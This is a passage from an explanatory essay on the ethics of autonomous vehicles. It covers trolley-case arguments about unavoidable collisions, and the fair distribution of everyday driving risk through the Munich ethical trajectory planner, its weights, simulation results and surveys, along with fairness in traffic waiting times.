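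Kirchmair thinks this silence leaves too much to manufacturers. He favours a rule that protects the larger group, and suggests imagining all road users behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which group they will be in. He distinguishes this from the hijacked aircraft case because road users all face similar risks, and a collision rule changes probabilities without targeting anyone for death. His argument is reasonable for people who share the road, but less convincing for somebody sitting in a café. She would have little reason to accept the swerve as a mere change in probabilities if it cut her chance of survival from 99 per cent to 5.

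The law on this point had not changed by spring 2026. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists the main legislative steps up to May. They include a 2025 ordinance that allows people to steer vehicles remotely and a 2026 bill that simplifies the terms for automated driving, but no new rule on unavoidable harm. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026), the transport committee recommended in March that parliament pass the bill, with an amendment to the decree's provisions on testing vehicles. The existing rules have also had little practical use because, according to the research service, manufacturers had not yet introduced highly automated cars in Germany in significant numbers.

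### Whether imagined cases matter to real cars

Nearly all the arguments in this dispute rely on thought experiments about runaway trolleys, organ thieves and cars in which it is certain whom the car will hit. If these thought experiments are irrelevant to real vehicles, the case for protecting bystanders loses much of its support. Keeling considers four arguments that they are irrelevant.

One objection to trolley cases is that real cars will never face such choices. Himmelreich argues that a car slow enough to choose between victims could probably stop, and that a car too fast to stop would probably lack the control to choose. Keeling offers a possible counterexample, in which a bus swerves into a car's lane on a narrow bridge and the car has to hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. He also thinks trolley cases would be useful even if Himmelreich were right. Physicists use the ideal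 gas law to predict how real gases behave, although no gas is ideal. Similarly, an imagined case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally.

In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians, or it can save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake. If he is right, reducing harm cannot be all that matters, even if such a case never occurs. The comparison with physics is slightly too generous, however, because physicists have measured how far real gases depart from the ideal gas law, while nobody has a comparable way to check how far a judgment about an imagined motorcyclist holds on a real road.

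Another argument is that trolley cases leave out things that matter in real collisions, such as who was at fault, what the manufacturer owes its passengers and, above all, risk. Keeling accepts that the cases cannot provide the whole answer. On the standard model of decisions under risk, the car maximises expected value, where u is the moral value of an outcome x and cr is the car's confidence in the corresponding state of the world ω:

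cr(ω₁)u(x₁) + cr(ω₂)u(x₂) + … + cr(ω_n)u(x_n)

Trolley cases help to determine u, the function that assigns moral value. Keeling argues that there is no point in calculating expected moral value before deciding what has moral value. He adds that u can distinguish between killing a person and allowing them to die.

This works well for considerations that people can trade against one another, but Hübner and White's constraint is harder to fit into the formula. Suppose the death of the woman on the pavement counts as w ordinary deaths. Swerving adds 0.94 to her risk of death and removes 3.76 expected deaths among the four pedestrians, so the car will spare her only if w is more than 4. If there were 40 pedestrians, w would have to be more than 40. No finite weight would protect her if the group were large enough, while an infinite weight would forbid any manoeuvre with the slightest chance of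 killing a bystander. A designer therefore has to decide how large a risk the constraint prohibits, and cannot learn this from a trolley case in which everyone knows the outcome.

Some critics object that cars could not follow rules based on trolley cases even if the rules were right. Engineers often train driving systems as neural networks, which learn from examples and do not apply explicit moral rules. Keeling thinks this objection is decisive against algorithms like Leben's, but not against his own use of the cases. Engineers can test a trained system against an account of what makes an action right without programming that account into the car.

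One principle drawn from trolley cases is the philosopher Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, it may be permissible to kill one person if the event that kills them also saves a larger number, but not if their death is merely a means of saving the others. Under this principle, diverting a trolley from five people onto a side track where it kills one can be permissible, because the diversion itself saves the five and the one person's death contributes nothing to saving them. Pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley is wrong because it uses their body as the means of saving the five.

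Kamm's principle explains why the car should not ram the motorcyclist, whose body would deflect the danger. But it seems to allow the car to swerve into the woman at the bus stop, since the four pedestrians would be just as safe if she were not there. Hübner and White would forbid this. Engineers who turn to trolley cases for guidance will therefore find at least two principles that conflict over whether a car may swerve into a bystander on an ordinary pavement. The cases are still relevant, but engineers have to examine the arguments for each principle instead of taking one from the literature.

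The remaining argument is Himmelreich's claim that a collision rule is a social choice. Keeling replies that a society can choose immoral principles, and also doubts that people reject laws merely because they have a moral basis. Hardly anybody objects to punishing theft and murder, although the case for doing so is partly moral. Three years after Awad and colleagues reported a strong public preference for sparing the young in collisions, the German Bundestag departed from that preference by passing a law that forbids cars to weigh people by age.

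## Sharing risk fairly in ordinary driving

Rules about unavoidable collisions rarely apply, but a self-driving car changes people's chances of being hurt whenever it picks a speed or a position in its lane. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car driving between a cyclist and a lorry. Moving towards the cyclist puts the cyclist in more danger, while moving towards the lorry endangers the car's own passengers more, because the lorry is much heavier than the car. Probably nobody will be hurt either way, but the car's position still determines who bears more of the risk.

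### From rare crashes to everyday risk

Risk depends on both the chance of a collision and how badly it would hurt people. In the dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) explains that philosophers and engineers had each been working on half of the problem. Philosophers who discussed trolley cases assumed that a collision was certain and asked who should be hurt. Engineers tried to make collisions less likely, and often treated other road users simply as obstacles.

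Everyday driving also avoids Himmelreich's objection that a car with enough control to choose between victims could probably stop. A car overtaking a cyclist has full control, and braking does not remove the need to choose how much room to leave.

Suppose that passing slightly too close to a cyclist adds one chance in a billion of killing them. A fleet that gives half a million rides a week and passes 20 cyclists that closely on each ride would do so 520 million times a year, and would kill an extra cyclist about every two years.

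Choosing in ignorance suits ordinary driving better than the swerve case, where either action left somebody almost certain to die. In ordinary driving, everybody is very likely to get home whatever the car does, so a chooser can insist on an acceptable minimum without making anyone's death almost certain. Someone who accepts slightly more risk as a passenger on Monday also gets some protection in return when cycling on Tuesday, though people who always travel by car or always cycle do not.

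### A cyclist and a lorry driver

Suppose a car can take either of two positions in its lane, and we can measure risk in units. The figures are invented and leave out the risk to the car's own passengers.

| | Nearer the cyclist | Nearer the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lorry driver's risk | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |
| Highest risk | 3 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 2 | 0 |

A car that minimises total risk drives nearer the cyclist. A car that follows maximin or tries to equalise the risks drives nearer the lorry. The lorry driver could complain that they bear 1.5 more units of risk to spare the cyclist half a unit. The cyclist could answer that they were in more danger to begin with.

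A person behind a veil of ignorance would care about their risk over a lifetime, not just in this one manoeuvre. Suppose that other traffic already exposes the cyclist to 10 units of risk and the lorry driver to 1, and that a third position would add 2 units for the cyclist and 4 for the lorry driver. Under maximin, this position is the worst of the three if we count only the risk from this manoeuvre, but the best if we include the risk from other traffic. The cyclist is then worst off in every case, and would have 12 units in total instead of 12.5 or 13. A planner that shares risk fairly within each manoeuvre can therefore share it unfairly overall.

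### The Munich planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software developed at the Technical University of Munich that makes such choices explicitly. Ten times a second, it generates many possible paths for the next couple of seconds, estimates the risk each creates for every road user, and follows the path that scores best.

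Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts where other people are likely to move and how uncertain the prediction is, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the chance of a serious injury, estimated from American crash records. It depends largely on how suddenly a collision changes a person's speed:

change in A's speed = (mass of B ÷ combined mass) × speed at which A and B meet

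If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. The planner also accounts for the fact that the cyclist has no metal shell. It does not use age or sex, or rank death against lifelong disability.

Five principles then guide the choice of path:

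- **Total risk:** the average risk of all road users should be low. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle.
- **Equality:** the average difference between any two people's risks should be small.
- **Maximin:** the greatest harm that anyone might suffer should be small, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** the risk of people who caused the danger counts for less.
- **Maximum acceptable risk:** the car should not take a path whose risk exceeds a fixed limit if it has another option.

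The first four go into a single formula. In the version that Geisslinger (2024) gives in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, the cost of a path for n road users is

w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B/n)·J_R

J_B is the average risk, J_E the average difference, J_M the greatest possible harm and J_R the sum of everyone's risks, each multiplied by that person's share of responsibility. The weights w_B, w_E and w_M add up to 1. The last term works as a discount, so if someone's responsibility is 0.3, their risk counts for 70 per cent of its normal value in the average. Responsibility is always below 1, so the car never gains by endangering the person at fault.

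Unlike Leben's maximin, which compares people's chances of survival, the Munich version compares only how bad a collision would be. Geisslinger and colleagues show that a car following this rule would inflict a harm of 0.99 on any number of people for certain rather than expose one person to a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 1. Equality used alone has an equally strange result, since the car would choose two certain deaths over leaving one person safe and the other with a 1 per cent chance of a scratch.

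Combining the principles mostly prevents such results. In the second example, equality would need about 99.99 per cent of the weight to prevail. A less obvious problem is that the answer can depend on who else the car detects. Suppose the car in the lorry example also detects three pedestrians on a distant pavement, who face no risk wherever it drives. The average difference between two people's risks is now 1.4 if the car stays nearer the cyclist and 1.5 if it moves nearer the lorry, because two risks of 2.5 differ more in total from the pedestrians' zero risk than risks of 3 and 1 do. Equality now favours staying nearer the cyclist instead of moving nearer the lorry, because of three people whom the decision does not affect.

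### What the simulations found

Geisslinger tested several versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and added up the harm from every collision. The combined planner used weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. The table also counts vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, among the other road users.

| What the planner minimised | Harm in the car itself | Harm to other road users | Harm to vulnerable road users | Total harm |
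|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm (maximin) | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Its own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk at all | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined planner caused 0.51 more harm to people in the car than the selfish planner did, and 0.84 less to everyone else. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by more than half. This is a good trade-off from any impartial standpoint.

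However, the equality and maximin terms contributed little to this result. A planner that minimised total risk did almost as well for vulnerable road users and caused slightly less harm overall. A planner using maximin alone harmed vulnerable road users more than the selfish planner did, although maximin is meant to protect whoever is worst off. The likely reason is that maximin ignores probability, so a car may avoid a severe but improbable crash by accepting a milder one that is much more likely.

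These totals come from few accidents, so the small differences may be due to chance. Many of the scenarios were deliberately dangerous, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. For this reason, Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle. In the 2022 article, where the principles had equal weights, vulnerable road users suffered about as much harm from the selfish planner as from the combined planner, even though the combined planner exposed them to less estimated risk.

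Adding a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000 to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a much bigger change than combining the principles made. The limit resembles the guaranteed minimum in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments. In ordinary driving, a car can usually stay within it, for example by waiting behind a slow scooter. A stricter limit of one in a million led to slightly more harm, 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that driving slowly or stopping caused accidents because the simulated traffic would not give way.

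### Who chooses the weights

The weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35 are averages from an online survey. After Geisslinger removed people who had clicked through too fast, 247 participants remained, mostly men and mostly German. Each answered nine questions about how to divide risk between two strangers. In one of them, the options were:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 | Unharmed |
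| Option B | 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 | 20% chance of a harm of 1 |

Total risk is 0.48 in both A and B. Equality favours B, where the two people's risks are 0.28 and 0.20. The Munich version of maximin favours A, where nobody can suffer a harm greater than 0.6. Geisslinger used nine such choices to calculate the weights that best fitted each participant's answers. For 81 per cent of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, which would happen about 7 per cent of the time if people answered at random.

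Geisslinger presents this as a use of Rawls's veil of ignorance, but the participants were closer to Smith's impartial spectator, because they were onlookers whom nobody asked to imagine being either stranger. The difference affects the weights. If harm scores measure how bad injuries are for people, a chooser with an equal chance of being either stranger would be indifferent between A and B, and would give total risk all the weight. Rawls's parties would not care about equality for its own sake either, because they feel no envy. An onlooker might care about it, and the participants gave it a little weight.

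An impartial standpoint can rule out some settings, such as extra weight for the company's own passengers, but it does not select one set of weights from those that remain. In the lorry example, if maximin compares people's risks, two sets of weights that favour nobody lead to different positions for the car. The survey's average weights put it nearer the lorry, while weights of 70 per cent for total risk, 10 per cent for equality and 20 per cent for maximin put it nearer the cyclist.

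The participants differed widely, and Geisslinger accepts that their average is a compromise rather than a consensus. He thinks a better survey would ask people which settings they could accept, even if they preferred others. This would bring the method closer to Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject. However, people can accept a setting out of indifference or because they have not understood it, and few have a sense of what 12 per cent equality means on the road.

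### Where people put the car

A task that asks people to position a car is easier to understand. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) reports a German survey in which each participant saw one of 29 traffic situations, with a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car to any of 99 positions. The closer it was to one of the road users, the more likely it was to hit them, and a collision would kill everyone involved. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle.

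When the vehicles on either side held different numbers of people, participants moved the car towards the one with fewer. Each additional person in the fuller vehicle shifted the car by about two positions, so with five people on one side and one on the other, it moved roughly nine positions from where it would otherwise have been. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, although they knew that a collision would be equally fatal to both.

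The middle position gives both neighbours the same risk and keeps the higher of their two risks as low as possible, so equality and maximin both favour it. By moving the car away from the middle, participants accepted unequal risks and a higher maximum risk to put fewer people in danger. But they moved it only a little, which suggests that most of them did not want to consider only the number of people in danger.

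Some participants imagined being the passenger in the self-driving car. The middle was also the safest place for them, yet they positioned the car much as the onlookers did. They knew their role and still accepted some extra risk for strangers. Krügel and Uhl contrast this with the more selfish answers in Bonnefon's surveys. They compare it to rescuing a child from a burning house, which more people would attempt if they had a chance of surviving.

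If this is right, designers need the veil less in ordinary driving, because self-interest distorts people's judgments less. The evidence is encouraging but limited. The passengers only imagined the risk, which the researchers had described as very small. More than half of the 4,104 people who started the survey could not finish it because they failed a comprehension question, so the rest may not represent the German public.

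Krügel also describes three studies with 1,011 Americans that varied the odds of death in a trolley problem. When all six people would die if hit, 92 per cent diverted the trolley from five people to one. When the five had an 80 per cent chance of escaping, 49 per cent still diverted it. This near-even split makes sense if people were counting expected deaths, since five people with a 20 per cent risk each amount to one expected death, the same as on the other track. Under maximin, the trolley should have stayed on course whenever the five had a better chance of surviving than the one. People answered similarly in a version with a self-driving car and road workers, with risks of at most 1 per cent.

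### Sharing roads and waiting times

For many years, self-driving cars will share the road with cars that people drive themselves. In a 2022 chapter on this mix, the philosopher Brian Berkey argued that companies should aim to reduce deaths and injuries, but should also distribute risk fairly. He concluded that they must not program their cars to systematically favor their own occupants over people in other vehicles, including those with human drivers. Making the roads safer for everyone would not justify doing so, because two fleets could prevent the same number of deaths while one left most of the remaining danger to people who could not afford to ride in it.

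The veil of ignorance works well here because people who did not know which kind of vehicle they would travel in would have no reason to favour either. It is less clear how they would treat a human driver whose bad driving causes much of the danger. Berkey's principle rules out systematic favouritism, but it allows a car's design to take account of who created the risk.

Self-driving cars also divide waiting time among road users. In *Engineering Social Justice into Traffic Control for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2016), Miloš Mladenović and Tristram McPherson pointed out that connected self-driving cars could coordinate with one another instead of relying on traffic lights. They argued that the designers of such a system should consider equal access to the roads as well as efficiency. Suppose that letting one car out of a side street would delay 20 cars on the main road by 5 seconds each, while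 holding it back would delay it by 90 seconds. A system that minimised total delay would hold it back, saving 10 seconds overall, and might do the same to the next car.

Mladenović and McPherson proposed letting people choose a priority level for each trip by spending non-monetary credits. A parent hurrying to hospital could then go ahead of someone going shopping, without having to be richer. This may be the easiest case for the veil of ignorance in driving, because nearly everyone is in a hurry on some days and not on others, nobody dies if the system gets it wrong, and a person who waits today can go first tomorrow. The difficulty is deciding how many credits to give people who depend on the roads more than others, such as carers who visit several patients a day.

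### Newer planners and commercial cars

Researchers have recently both adopted and criticised the Munich cost formula. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) use its measure of risk to train a driving system by reinforcement learning. The system learns from rewards for driving well and a penalty that grows when the expected risk to road users exceeds a set limit. It is trained most on dangerous moments, which are rare in recorded traffic. Li and Okhrin report that it produced less risk than the comparison methods without driving worse. But the system gains little reward for reducing risk further once it is below the limit, so whoever sets the limit makes much of the moral decision. The trained network is also harder to inspect than a formula with three weights.

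Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner assesses risk only from the car's position. When a car overtakes in a driver's blind spot, its planner may have an exact path for it, but the other driver does not know the car is there. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other people are about the car. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared counting only the car's own risk with counting everybody's. Counting everybody's raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Counting only other people's risk gave the worst overall results, because it endangered the car without making the others consistently much safer.

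This planner adds up the car's risk and other people's with equal weight, so it minimises total risk and has no separate term for the worst off. Harsanyi's equal-chance chooser would approve of it, but it might not satisfy the experts quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). One said that cars should treat all road users equally whatever their wealth, and another said that they should adjust their driving at junctions to protect vulnerable people. The planner meets the first demand, but it is guaranteed to meet the second only when doing so also lowers the total risk.

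Little is publicly known about whether commercial cars follow any of these principles. The best evidence is a series of patents that Krügel describes. In patents from 2014 to 2019, Google and later Waymo described a method for comparing manoeuvres by their expected costs, including the risks to other road users, which could give pedestrians more consideration. Another Google patent, from 2014, describes a car that moves away from a lorry for its own safety, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other side. It also mentions leaving cyclists more room. These patents show that the company had considered how to divide risk, but not that its robotaxis use the method or how much weight they would give different people.

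Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Geisslinger never tested the Munich planner in a real vehicle, and the unoptimised prototype took more than twice as long as a standard planner, but nearly all the extra time went on estimating risks. Calculating how to share them took about 0.1 per cent of it. A company that already estimates the risk to everyone around its cars could therefore apply a principle of fairness with almost no extra computation.

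Regulators could measure from the roadside how much room a robotaxi leaves for cyclists and for lorries, so they would not have to rely on the company's claims. They could not easily find out how it would behave in the swerve case, which may never happen.
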